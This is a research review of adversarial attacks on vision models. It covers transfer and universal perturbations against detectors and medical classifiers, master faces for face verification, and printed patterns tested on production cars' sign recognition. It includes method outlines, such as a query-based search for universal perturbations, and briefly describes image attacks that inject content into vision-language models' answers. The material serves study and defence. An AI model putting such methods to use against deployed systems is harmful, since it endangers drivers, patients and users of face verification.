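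Much the same thing happened in the benchmark. The table shows the relative fall in each measure on YOLOv3 for versions of two attacks built against Faster R-CNN. EBAD is designed to relabel objects, while OSFD is designed to cause errors of any kind.

| Attack | Fall in mAP | Fall in APloc | Fall in CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 69.3% | 18.1% | 40.7% |
| OSFD | 70.4% | 70.0% | 42.8% |

YOLOv3 still located most objects under EBAD but missed most of them under OSFD, although the attacks lowered mAP by nearly the same amount. A car that brakes for any obstacle, whatever its class, would be much safer under EBAD.

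When Winter and colleagues built EBAD against YOLOv3 itself, CSR fell by 51.0%, from 85.8% to 42.0%, while APloc fell by only 19.5%, from 79.6% to 64.1%. mAP fell by 74.5%. It can fall further than the other two because a pedestrian relabelled as a bicycle counts as a missing pedestrian in one class and a false bicycle in another.

The two measures also help to show what OSFD does, which its category, "random output", doesn't specify. With YOLOv3 as both surrogate and victim, CSR fell to 25.6% and APloc to 5.2%. The detector still found and correctly named about a quarter of the objects. APloc would have been at least about 25% if those boxes had ranked first, so many false or badly misplaced boxes must have ranked above them. OSFD therefore made the detector report many false objects as well as miss real ones. This fits its design, which suppresses an object's features and amplifies those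 around it to create false detections.

The benchmark includes no vanishing attack, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with published code. Its APloc and CSR results for the detectors FCOS and Mask R-CNN are also identical to the last decimal for every attack, although their mAP results differ. At least one of the two rows is probably a copying error, so neither is reliable.

### Whether attacks carry over to other detectors

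The benchmark also tested whether an attack built on one detector works on others without further queries. The images came from VOC2007, a standard set of photographs with 20 classes. The table shows the relative fall in mAP. CAA, another mislabelling attack, also changes surrounding objects so that the scene remains plausible. The backbone is the part of a detector that extracts features from the image.

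| Detector | Backbone | EBAD, built on YOLOv3 | CAA | OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | OSFD, built on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 74.5% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 72.5% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 12.1% | 10.6% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 4.5% | 3.8% | 27.3% | 40.2% |

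EBAD and CAA used both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, so their results measure transfer only on the other three detectors. Of these, the two attacks worked fairly well on DETR and had little effect on YOLOX or DINO. OSFD caused large losses on every detector except DINO.

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer from convolutional networks to modern transformer detectors, but their results support a narrower claim about detectors with transformer backbones. OSFD reduced the mAP of DETR, a transformer detector with a convolutional backbone, by about 90%. The loss on DINO, which has a transformer backbone called Swin, was 27.3%, rising to 40.2% when OSFD used a surrogate with a smaller Swin backbone. The paper's text gives 27.3% as OSFD's effect on DINO, but its results include the higher figure.

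An attacker with a surrogate closer to DINO might therefore do even better. DINO was also the most accurate detector in the benchmark and had a large backbone, so its resistance may not come only from its architecture. Neither this benchmark nor the tests by Navaratnarajah and colleagues included YOLO26 or RF-DETR, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the newest detectors.

PhantomSponges, the only universal attack in the benchmark, adds false objects to overload NMS and is designed to preserve the real detections. It lowered mAP by 16.0% on YOLOv3, the detector on which Winter and colleagues built it, by 19.1% on YOLOX and by 2.3% on DINO. On YOLOv3, APloc fell by 10.1% and CSR by 11.4%, so the attack did not fully preserve the real detections. These small losses are little evidence of whether it slowed detection, its main aim, because the benchmark did not measure delay. Low-confidence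 false boxes can take time to process and still rank too low to affect mAP much.

The older TOG attacks transferred poorly even between two versions of the same detector. Winter and colleagues generated the attack images on the YOLOv3 supplied with TOG, then tested them on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used software collection. The table gives the remaining mAP on a scale from 0 to 100.

| TOG attack | YOLOv3 supplied with TOG | YOLOv3 in MMDetection |
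|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

On the second version, the untargeted attack lowered mAP by about 16 points, the vanishing attack by 9, the fabrication attack by 8 and the mislabelling attacks by about 6. Untargeted attacks also transfer best between classifiers. But an attack that may cause any error has an advantage when results are measured by mAP, so the comparison doesn't show how many objects each attack removed or relabelled.

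Even resizing an image can undo a perturbation. AFOG, a recent white-box attack designed for transformer detectors, left DETR with an mAP of 13.23 on images at the size the attack had used. When Winter and colleagues resized the same images to their original dimensions, mAP rose to 66.56, so they left AFOG out of the main benchmark.

### When the failure is not the one the attacker wanted

An attack is named for its goal, but the detector may fail in another way. This affects success rates, as in relabelling attacks built on Faster R-CNN and tested on RetinaNet.

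| Intended change | What RetinaNet reported | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa to bicycle | No sofa and no bicycle in its place | Failure |
| Horse to cat | A sheep | Failure |
| Dog to boat | A boat, while a person and a cat disappeared | Success |

The attacker failed to turn the sofa into a bicycle, but the sofa still vanished. A low success rate for relabelling therefore doesn't mean that the detector worked properly in the remaining cases. Conversely, the last example is recorded only as a "success", although two objects went missing. Objects more often disappeared instead of being relabelled when the perturbation budget was small, possibly because a weak perturbation can lower the correct class's score below the threshold without raising the chosen class's score above it.

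Untargeted attacks can also produce a mixture of failures. In a white-box example, Li and Shafto altered only the pixels of a person, and Faster R-CNN then missed a kite and a baseball elsewhere in the picture and reported bananas that weren't there. The false bananas did not affect the success rate, which depended only on the one object selected in each image.

Measurements of EBAD suggest that unintended failures become relatively more common when a relabelling attack is used on a detector it was not built for. The table gives the relative falls under the version built against YOLOv3.

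| Detector | Fall in APloc | Fall in CSR |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 21.3% | 52.9% |
| DETR | 20.1% | 34.3% |
| YOLOX | 8.4% | 10.7% |
| DINO | 3.6% | 2.8% |

On the two surrogates, CSR fell about two and a half times as much as APloc, as expected from an attack that mainly relabels objects. On DETR, APloc fell about as much as on the surrogates but CSR fell much less, so the attack was about as good at disrupting object locations but worse at changing labels. On YOLOX, the two falls were nearly equal, so missing or false boxes probably made up a larger share of the errors there.

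## One perturbation for many inputs

Most of the attacks described so far fit a new perturbation to each image. A universal attack adds the same perturbation v to every image, and researchers usually measure its success by the fooling rate. If k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x, then for n images:

fooling rate = (number of images for which k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) / n

The n images should not include any that the attacker used to compute v. Otherwise, a high rate may only show that v works on the images used to compute it.

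### Attacks that average accuracy can confuse

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 1,000 street photographs, 100 from each of ten classes. One attacker searches for a separate perturbation for each photograph, another uses a universal perturbation, and a third uses a fixed perturbation that affects only stop signs.

| | Separate attacks | Universal | Stop signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images that fail | 800 | 800 | 100 |
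| Accuracy afterwards | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Queries in advance | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Queries for these 1,000 images | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Where the failures are | 80 in each class | all of eight classes, none of two | all stop signs |

The first two attacks both have a fooling rate of 80%, but they need different numbers of queries. Separate attacks take an average of 200 queries for each new image. The universal attack uses 100,000 queries on a sample of other images and none after that, so it needs fewer queries in total when the attacker alters more than 500 images.

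The attacks also differ in which classes they affect. The universal attack in this example makes the classifier fail on every image outside two classes, so someone who only processes images from those two would notice nothing. The third attack stops the classifier from recognising any stop signs, but it lowers accuracy by only 10 points, which could be mistaken for a slightly worse model.

### The first universal perturbations

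The 2016 paper *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* tested six ImageNet classifiers then in common use. For each classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used gradients to compute a single perturbation from 10,000 training images, with an L∞ budget of 10 out of 255. They then added each perturbation to 50,000 new images and also tried it on the other five networks.

| Network used to compute v | Fooling rate on the same network | Fooling rates on the other five |
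|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The perturbations generalized beyond the sample, with fooling rates on new images within two percentage points of those on the sample. A perturbation computed from a much smaller sample of 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

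Only the last column describes a black-box attack. The highest rates in that column come from similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The two VGG networks with the lowest rates in the middle column were also the best surrogates overall, so success on the surrogate predicts success on the victim poorly.

The attack was untargeted, meaning that the algorithm only looked for a change of label, but a few "dominant labels" accounted for most of GoogLeNet's errors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after the attack. The arrows formed separate groups, and nearly all the arrows in each group pointed to the same label.

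### Computing one without gradients

Besides using transfer, an attacker can choose the perturbation from a small family of patterns that tend to fool classifiers. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) used a version of Perlin noise, a technique for drawing natural-looking textures in films, in which four numbers determine the pattern. They drew 1,000 patterns at random, with an L∞ budget of 16, and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet images.

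The universal evasion rate is the share of images that the model mislabels under a perturbation, including those it mislabeled before the attack. Inception v3 mislabeled 22.3% of images without any perturbation and 27.0% with ordinary random noise. The median Perlin pattern raised this to 57.7% and the best one to 73.2%. The best pattern therefore caused new errors on at least 50.9% of the images.

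Co and colleagues then used Bayesian optimisation to tune the four numbers on only 50 images. The resulting pattern had an evasion rate of 71.4% on the 5,000 test images. The search needed only the top label and converged within 100 trials of 50 images each, or about 5,000 queries. The tuning added little, since about one random pattern in fifty was already this good.

In these experiments, the patterns also tended to fool the model on the same images. Many images were misclassified under almost every pattern, and many others under almost none. Of all the images, 6.4% withstood all 1,000 patterns, whereas practically none would have if each pattern had fooled the model on an unrelated set of images. Gabor noise, a different kind of texture, mostly affected the same images. An attacker whose first universal pattern fails on an image will therefore often fail with a second.

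The wrong labels, however, were more varied than in the 2016 experiment. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, no single label accounted for more than 10% of the images. But one Gabor pattern caused 37.8% of the images it fooled to be labelled "window screen". A universal perturbation can therefore have a high fooling rate without a dominant label, although dominant labels are common.

The third route is to search for the perturbation directly with queries. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, start with no perturbation and repeat the following steps up to 5,000 times:

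1. Choose a smooth wave pattern at random.
2. Add a small amount of it to the perturbation, and query the model with every image in the sample.
3. Keep the change if the model's total confidence in the original labels falls. If it doesn't, try subtracting the pattern instead.

They tested the search on skin photographs, X-rays and retinal scans, limiting the perturbation's L2 norm for the first two and its L∞ norm for the third. The table shows fooling rates on new images, with the rates for random perturbations of the same size in brackets.

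| Images | Classes | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 78.8% (13.6%) | 71.9% (11.1%) | 76.6% (5.3%) |
| Retinal scans | 4 | 44.9% (3.3%) | 69.3% (4.3%) | 75.1% (2.0%) |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 41.8% (2.1%) | 51.5% (5.9%) | 50.0% (1.8%) |

The X-ray results stop near 50% because the perturbation made the models label almost every image "pneumonia", which was already the label for half of them. A linear classifier with two balanced classes would have the same limit. But white-box universal perturbations had reached about 80% on the same task by also making the models label pneumonia images "normal", so the limit came from the black-box search, not the models.

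The search also takes many queries, between 5 and 10 million for 5,000 rounds with the 1,000 skin images. Koga and Takemoto argue that this number matters little because the attacker can reuse the result on any image, but that holds only if the service lets someone send millions of queries. A smaller sample requires fewer queries, and 100 skin images were enough for a fooling rate above 50% on two of the three networks.

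### Universal attacks on a chosen label or class

To make the attack targeted, Koga and Takemoto keep a change if it raises the total confidence in a chosen label. They tried one serious diagnosis and one harmless label for each kind of image. The figures in brackets are again for random perturbations, and mostly reflect how many images already had the label.

| Images | Target label | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
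|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | melanoma | 60.9% (10.4%) | 81.2% (10.6%) | 79.0% (7.7%) |
| Skin lesions | ordinary mole | 63.8% (64.8%) | 76.0% (66.6%) | 80.0% (72.4%) |
| Retinal scans | abnormal blood vessels | 92.2% (25.2%) | 93.5% (24.8%) | 97.9% (24.6%) |
| Retinal scans | normal | 27.3% (27.2%) | 28.6% (28.3%) | 25.1% (26.5%) |
| Chest X-rays | pneumonia | 91.8% (45.9%) | 97.6% (42.4%) | 97.1% (48.5%) |
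| Chest X-rays | normal | 67.1% (54.4%) | 53.8% (57.6%) | 97.4% (51.5%) |

On VGG-16, the perturbation added about 8 points to reach 80.0% for "ordinary mole" and 71 to reach 79.0% for "melanoma". Without the brackets, the two results would look equally good.

A single perturbation could make most patients look ill, but it usually could not make ill patients look healthy, which is the more dangerous error. Koga and Takemoto suggest that the search had too little information and that the datasets may have been unbalanced. Imbalance can explain only the skin image results, because the other two datasets were balanced. White-box attacks did produce the harmless labels, so a better black-box search might too.

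Choosing which images fail is different from choosing the label they receive. A class-discriminative universal perturbation, like the stop-sign attack in the example, is meant to cause errors on some classes but not the rest. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* lists CD-UAP as one such method for classifiers.

For detectors, the closest experiment is in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Teli and Oh, 2021). They adapted U-DOS, a white-box universal vanishing attack, to lower Faster R-CNN's confidence in one category at a time. They used only images in which the detector had found at least one object of that category. This avoids counting objects that the detector would have missed anyway, a practice they criticise in other studies.

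Perturbations too weak for viewers to see hid the chosen category in most images when it was cars, trucks, traffic lights or stop signs, but not when it was people. As the perturbations grew stronger, people were the hardest to hide, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. This order nearly matches how common the categories are in the training data, where 64,115 images contain people and 1,734 contain stop signs. The ranking may therefore depend more on the amount of training data than on the objects themselves.

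Teli and Oh did not report whether the detector still found objects in the other classes, so the experiment shows that an attacker can aim a universal perturbation at one class, but not that the perturbation affects only that class. They also took their images from the detector's training set and described no separate test on unseen images.

### Making objects vanish from every image

The universal version of *TOG* is designed to make a detector miss every object in any image. Chow and colleagues computed one perturbation per detector from 12,800 training images and tested it on the full test set. The table compares the mAP (from 0 to 100) under this perturbation with the mAP under a vanishing attack fitted to each image. Both attacks had the same budget.

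| Detector and dataset | No attack | Universal | Fitted to each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), VOC | 83.4 | 14.2 | 0.3 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet), VOC | 72.5 | 20.4 | 0.6 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.1 | 31.8 | 5.6 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.8 | 46.2 | 9.9 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53), COCO | 54.9 | 12.7 | 0.5 |

The universal attack was weaker on every detector, as expected, but much faster to apply. For YOLOv3 with MobileNet, computing the perturbation took 8 hours. Adding it to an image then took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for a fitted attack. Including the 8 hours, the universal attack takes less total time after about 78,000 images, or 43 minutes of video at 30 frames per second. More importantly, only the universal attack is fast enough for live video at that rate.

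*TOG* calls this a black-box attack because applying the finished perturbation requires no access to the detector. But computing it did require gradients, and the results in the table come from the same detectors used to compute the perturbations. The paper shows only one example image of transfer to other detectors.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) offer better evidence on transfer in *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*. They trained a network to generate universal perturbations against an image classifier, then added these to photographs and ran detectors on which the network had never been tested. With an L∞ budget of 20, the best perturbation lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 40.9 to 10.0 and Faster R-CNN's from 69.5 to 24.1. In the example images, the detectors missed most of the affected objects and mislabelled a few. Tiling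 the perturbation across the photograph worked better than stretching it to fit.

One of their results suggests that the surrogate may matter less than it seems. With a second type of generator, mAP fell by almost the same amount whichever of three classifiers they used and however many classes they included in training. The generator may have produced much the same pattern each time. This would fit with *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (Zhang, 2021), which found that plain stripes or a checkerboard, with no optimisation, made a strong attack on classifiers and also worked on detectors.

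The Perlin patterns of Co and colleagues also worked on YOLOv3. Three quarters of the patterns at least halved its mAP on COCO, while random noise of the same size left mAP at about 0.34. For people, recall fell sharply and precision rose slightly, so the detector was missing people rather than adding false detections. For zebras, recall and precision both fell, which suggests false detections as well. An untargeted universal pattern can cause mainly vanishing in one class and a mixture of failures in another.

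### Phantom objects in every frame

PhantomSponges does the opposite and fills every image with false objects to slow the detector down. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, compute the perturbation with gradients, using an objective that has three parts:

- It raises the confidence of candidate boxes that are below the threshold, but only up to the threshold. Once a box passes, the attack can concentrate on the others.
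- It shrinks the boxes, so that they overlap less and NMS deletes fewer of them in each round.
- It rewards overlap between the boxes found before and after the attack, to preserve the real objects.

The last part conflicts with the first. Shapira and colleagues computed perturbations from 1,500 driving images and tested them on 500 others with a small YOLOv5 model. The table compares a version meant to preserve the real objects with one that isn't.

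| | Candidates reaching NMS | NMS time | Real objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Preserving real objects | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Not preserving them | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

The preserving version made the whole detection process 45% slower and still lost almost a quarter of the objects. The paper's most striking result, a drop from about 40 to 16 frames per second on video, comes from the other version. A car under that attack would detect objects more slowly and miss most of what is on the road.

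The preserving version puts most of its phantom objects at the sides of the picture, because real objects in driving scenes tend to be near the centre. Everyday photographs in PASCAL VOC have no such regularity, and with the same settings only 3,000 candidates reached NMS. So a universal perturbation works better when the images have more in common.

Transfer changed the failure from delay to missed objects. When Shapira and colleagues added the non-preserving YOLOv5 perturbation to images for YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, at most 10 candidates reached NMS and there was no delay, but the two detectors found only 10% and 5% of the real objects. They count this as a failed transfer, which is right for an attack on speed, but the perturbation was very effective as a vanishing attack. A perturbation computed on all three versions together did slow all three.

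### Master faces

In face verification, the population at risk is users rather than images. The system stores a template for each enrolled person and accepts a new photograph if it is similar enough to that template. A master face is one face that matches many people's templates. It isn't strictly a perturbation, because the attacker generates the whole picture, but it can be used against many users, just as a universal perturbation can be applied to many images.

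*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) describes a black-box method. A generator network produces realistic faces, and an evolutionary search looks for the one that matches the most people. To cover more people, the attacker repeats the search on those the earlier faces did not match. In some cases, a single face matched more than 20% of the people in LFW, a standard dataset of 5,749 identities. The follow-up, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), tested more systems and found a three-dimensional face that matched over 32% of another dataset.

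*Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reports that an earlier set of nine master faces matched 43.82% of the people in LFW, about 2,500 in total. At the threshold used, the system would wrongly accept a random stranger about once in 1,000 comparisons, so nine ordinary faces would match about 1% of them. The paper's own attack starts from any face the attacker chooses and makes nine versions that people can't tell apart but that match different users.

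Researchers disagree about how serious a threat master faces are. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, suggest that master faces lie in crowded regions of the space in which a system compares faces. They conclude that the threat is real, because the master faces generally still matched in simulated attacks that presented them to a camera. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) objects that earlier studies used older recognition models and small tests. In its own tests, when one model generated the faces and another checked them, the faces did about as well as strangers who make no effort to impersonate anyone.

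These findings are compatible if high coverage depends on access to the victim's model. An attacker who can run or repeatedly query the victim's recognition system may well find a master face for it. An attacker who has to rely on a different model probably can't, so master faces probably transfer much less well than the universal perturbations for ImageNet classifiers.

### Universal attacks on current models

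The 2016 fooling rates of 78% to 94% come from attacks with full access to convolutional networks that are more than ten years old. Attacks on networks of that generation have since become stronger. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compared its method with the 2016 algorithm, using AlexNet as the surrogate and only 500 images. The fooling rate rose from 48.7% to 96.1% on AlexNet, and from an average of 19.5% to 50.9% on four other networks. Attackers may not need photographs. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) includes results for an earlier method that uses none. That method's perturbation, made on AlexNet, fooled four other networks on 44% to 72% of images.

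The main comparisons in both papers use mostly old convolutional networks, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several studies in which universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks had limited effect on vision transformers. *CaptionFool* (2026), which presents a universal attack on image-captioning models, likewise describes vision transformers as more robust but still vulnerable.

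The fooling rate is hard to define for vision-language models, which answer in text, because almost any change to the image may alter the wording, so researchers define success by the task. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a surrogate model to compute one image perturbation and a fixed word substitution, which together make other models match pictures with the wrong texts. *LAMP* (2026) attacks models that compare several images at once. It reports success rates of about 70% against each of two defences, while an earlier method reached 56% against one of them.

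*VisInject* (2026) applies the distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks to these models. It scores 6,615 pairs of responses separately for disruption (whether the answer changed) and injection (whether the attacker's content appeared in it). A universal image that reliably disrupts a model's answers may rarely inject the attacker's content.

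## Tests on deployed cars and commercial image services

In most experiments so far, researchers gave a model an image and recorded the labels or boxes it returned. In a car sold to the public, the detector is one part of a larger system that processes a stream of camera frames and decides what to show the driver. An outside attacker can't send image files to this system or read its boxes, and can only change what is in front of the camera. Tests on such cars are therefore mostly transfer attacks, which researchers carry out by driving the car past a printed pattern.

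### Three hiding attacks on four cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four production cars. They focused on hiding attacks, which most directly defeat the purpose of a sign-recognition system. They chose the three whose original papers had shown that a printed pattern made using one detector could also hide signs from others: RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing*; and FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022).

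RP2, SIB and FTE had no published code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original authors. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the papers. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

Wang and colleagues tested four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they do not reveal which model they left out or which car gave which result. Car 1 recognises only stop signs, cars 3 and 4 only speed-limit signs, and car 2 both. The researchers tested each of these five car-sign pairs with three attacks and two surrogates (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN), and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

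The researchers could not see the detectors' bounding boxes, so they judged each attack by what the car displayed. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed-limit sign. Without an attack, the cars displayed the sign in every run. The table combines the runs for both surrogates.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed-limit sign, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
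|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%), while the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6%. The two figures measure different things, because earlier papers generally counted the share of video frames in which the attack worked, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past the sign.

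Only RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLOv5 worked, each hiding the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers, and FTE, which had the highest, failed on every car. Success on research detectors therefore predicted success on these cars poorly. Even car 2 displayed the speed-limit sign under all six attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may tune accuracy separately for each type of sign, but they could not check this from outside.

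### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues then tested what the cars do after a detected sign disappears. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present in every run. When the sign was a speed limit, for example, the car displayed the limit as it passed the empty spot. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for no more than about three seconds.

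Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorisation. The system stores a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed that position. Car 1 did not do this in any run.

Spatial memorisation makes a sign harder to hide. A sticker might defeat the detector for most of the car's approach but fail for one second. If the system stores the sign during that second, the driver still sees the stop-sign symbol and the attack fails.

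However, spatial memory cannot fully explain the low success rate. Car 1 had no spatial memory and still displayed the stop sign under all six attacks, while both successful combinations were on car 2, which has spatial memory. Differences between the detectors may matter just as much.

### Every moment or any moment

A hiding attack on a car with spatial memory has to succeed at every moment when the system could store the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the system report a sign that isn't there, has to succeed at only one such moment, because the system then stores the false sign. Similarly, in a single image, a hiding attack has to suppress every candidate box for the sign, while an appearing attack needs only one box to report a false sign.

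Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. Let d be the distance at which the detector normally starts to recognise the sign, v the car's speed and t the shortest time in which the system can store a sign. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) moments. If researchers divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each, f₁ to fₙ, the chances of success for the whole drive are:

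- Hiding: SysHA = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n)
- Appearing: SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

Suppose a drive has ten moments and each attack works at each moment with a probability of 50%. The hiding attack then succeeds with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and the appearing attack with a probability of 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%, although both average 50% over frames. To succeed on half of all drives, the hiding attack would need a success rate of about 93% at each moment, while the appearing attack would need only about 7%.

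Wang and colleagues also prove that SysAA is never lower than SysHA when the two attacks have the same frame rates. With two stretches and one moment in each, there are four possible outcomes. Hiding succeeds only if the attack works at both moments, which has a probability of f₁f₂. Appearing succeeds in that case and also when the attack works at just one moment, so its probability is

f₁f₂ + f₁(1 − f₂) + (1 − f₁)f₂.

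The additional terms cannot be negative, and the same argument works for any number of moments.

The published proof also uses this expansion when a stretch contains more or less than one moment, although the expansion is not exact in those cases. The result still holds if the approach contains at least one full moment. If a is the average of f₁ to fₙ, SysHA is at most aᵐ, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. For the same reason, SysAA is at least 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ. When m is 1 or more, SysHA is therefore at most a and SysAA is at least a.

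The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the formulas multiply the rates as if the moments were independent. All the moments in one drive share the same printed pattern, camera and weather. In the extreme case, an attack works either at all ten moments or at none, so hiding and appearing both succeed on 50% of drives. Appearing still can't be harder than hiding, because an attack that works at every moment also works at one.

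Wang and colleagues used the formulas to re-examine the three hiding attacks. They tested printed stop-sign patterns outdoors, using the detectors on which each attack was built.

| Attack | Average share of frames in which the sign was hidden | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in all frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, and the low rate at close range accounts for much of the drop in its score. On six other detectors, the three attacks hid the sign in an average of 39.1% of frames, while their average SysHA was 12.6%.

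SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. The hiding version looked about three times as successful as the appearing version when measured by frames on SIB's own detector. When the measurement included memory, the appearing version did better, reaching 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. On the six other detectors, the appearing version reached 64.2% and the hiding version 12.4%.

These percentages depend on t, which Wang and colleagues did not measure precisely. They know only that one second was enough for three of the cars, so they averaged the results over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds from 25 to 35 mph. At 30 mph, a 30-metre approach contains about two moments if t is 1 second and about 45 if t is 0.05 seconds, so the true figure for a particular car could be far from the average.

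### What the four-car test leaves open

The cars drove at 5 mph, the speed limit in the rooftop car park where the tests took place. By the paper's formula, this low speed makes hiding harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the slower car has many more chances to store the sign. If t is 1 second and an attack has a 95% chance of hiding the sign at each moment, it succeeds on about 32% of drives at 5 mph and 83% at 30 mph. Hiding attacks may therefore succeed more often at normal road speeds than in these tests, although motion blur could also spoil the printed pattern.

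The tests also included only three runs per combination, and an attack that works on half of all drives would fail all three 12.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not change the results, since no combination gave mixed results. They also explain that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed completely in that time. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons.

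Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This figure is not a reliable lower bound, because they count all cars sold by the five listed brands, including the one they did not test, and assume that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

They did not test appearing attacks or mislabelling on the cars, so their evidence that appearing attacks are easier comes from the formulas and from research detectors. The effect of memory on a misread speed limit would depend on the system's design. If the system keeps the first class it detects, the attack has to work when the sign is still far away, but if later detections replace earlier ones, it has to work just before the car passes the sign.

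### Tests on one or two cars

Before the four-car study, researchers had usually tried an attack on a single car model. Jia and colleagues tested FTE on a 2021 car that recognised only speed limits. They altered a 40 speed-limit sign with a hiding attack and, separately, with an untargeted mislabelling attack. In both cases, the car did not display the correct limit after passing the sign. Jia's team confirmed to Wang and colleagues that it had tried each attack only once.

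The two attacks had the same criterion for success, so the test doesn't show whether the car missed the sign or misread it. Jia and colleagues describe the result as potentially life-threatening for autonomous vehicles, but they observed only a missing speed limit on a screen.

They also tested all four of their attacks on research detectors, counting the share of frames. The patterns came from YOLOv5.

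| Attack | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Untargeted mislabelling | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Targeted mislabelling | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Appearing | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that hiding and untargeted attacks transfer better because they only have to remove features, while the other two have to imitate the features of a particular sign. This is reasonable for single frames, but against a system with spatial memory, even the appearing attack's 11.9% success rate on RetinaNet could be enough. If that rate applied independently at each of ten moments, the false sign would appear at least once on about 72% of drives.

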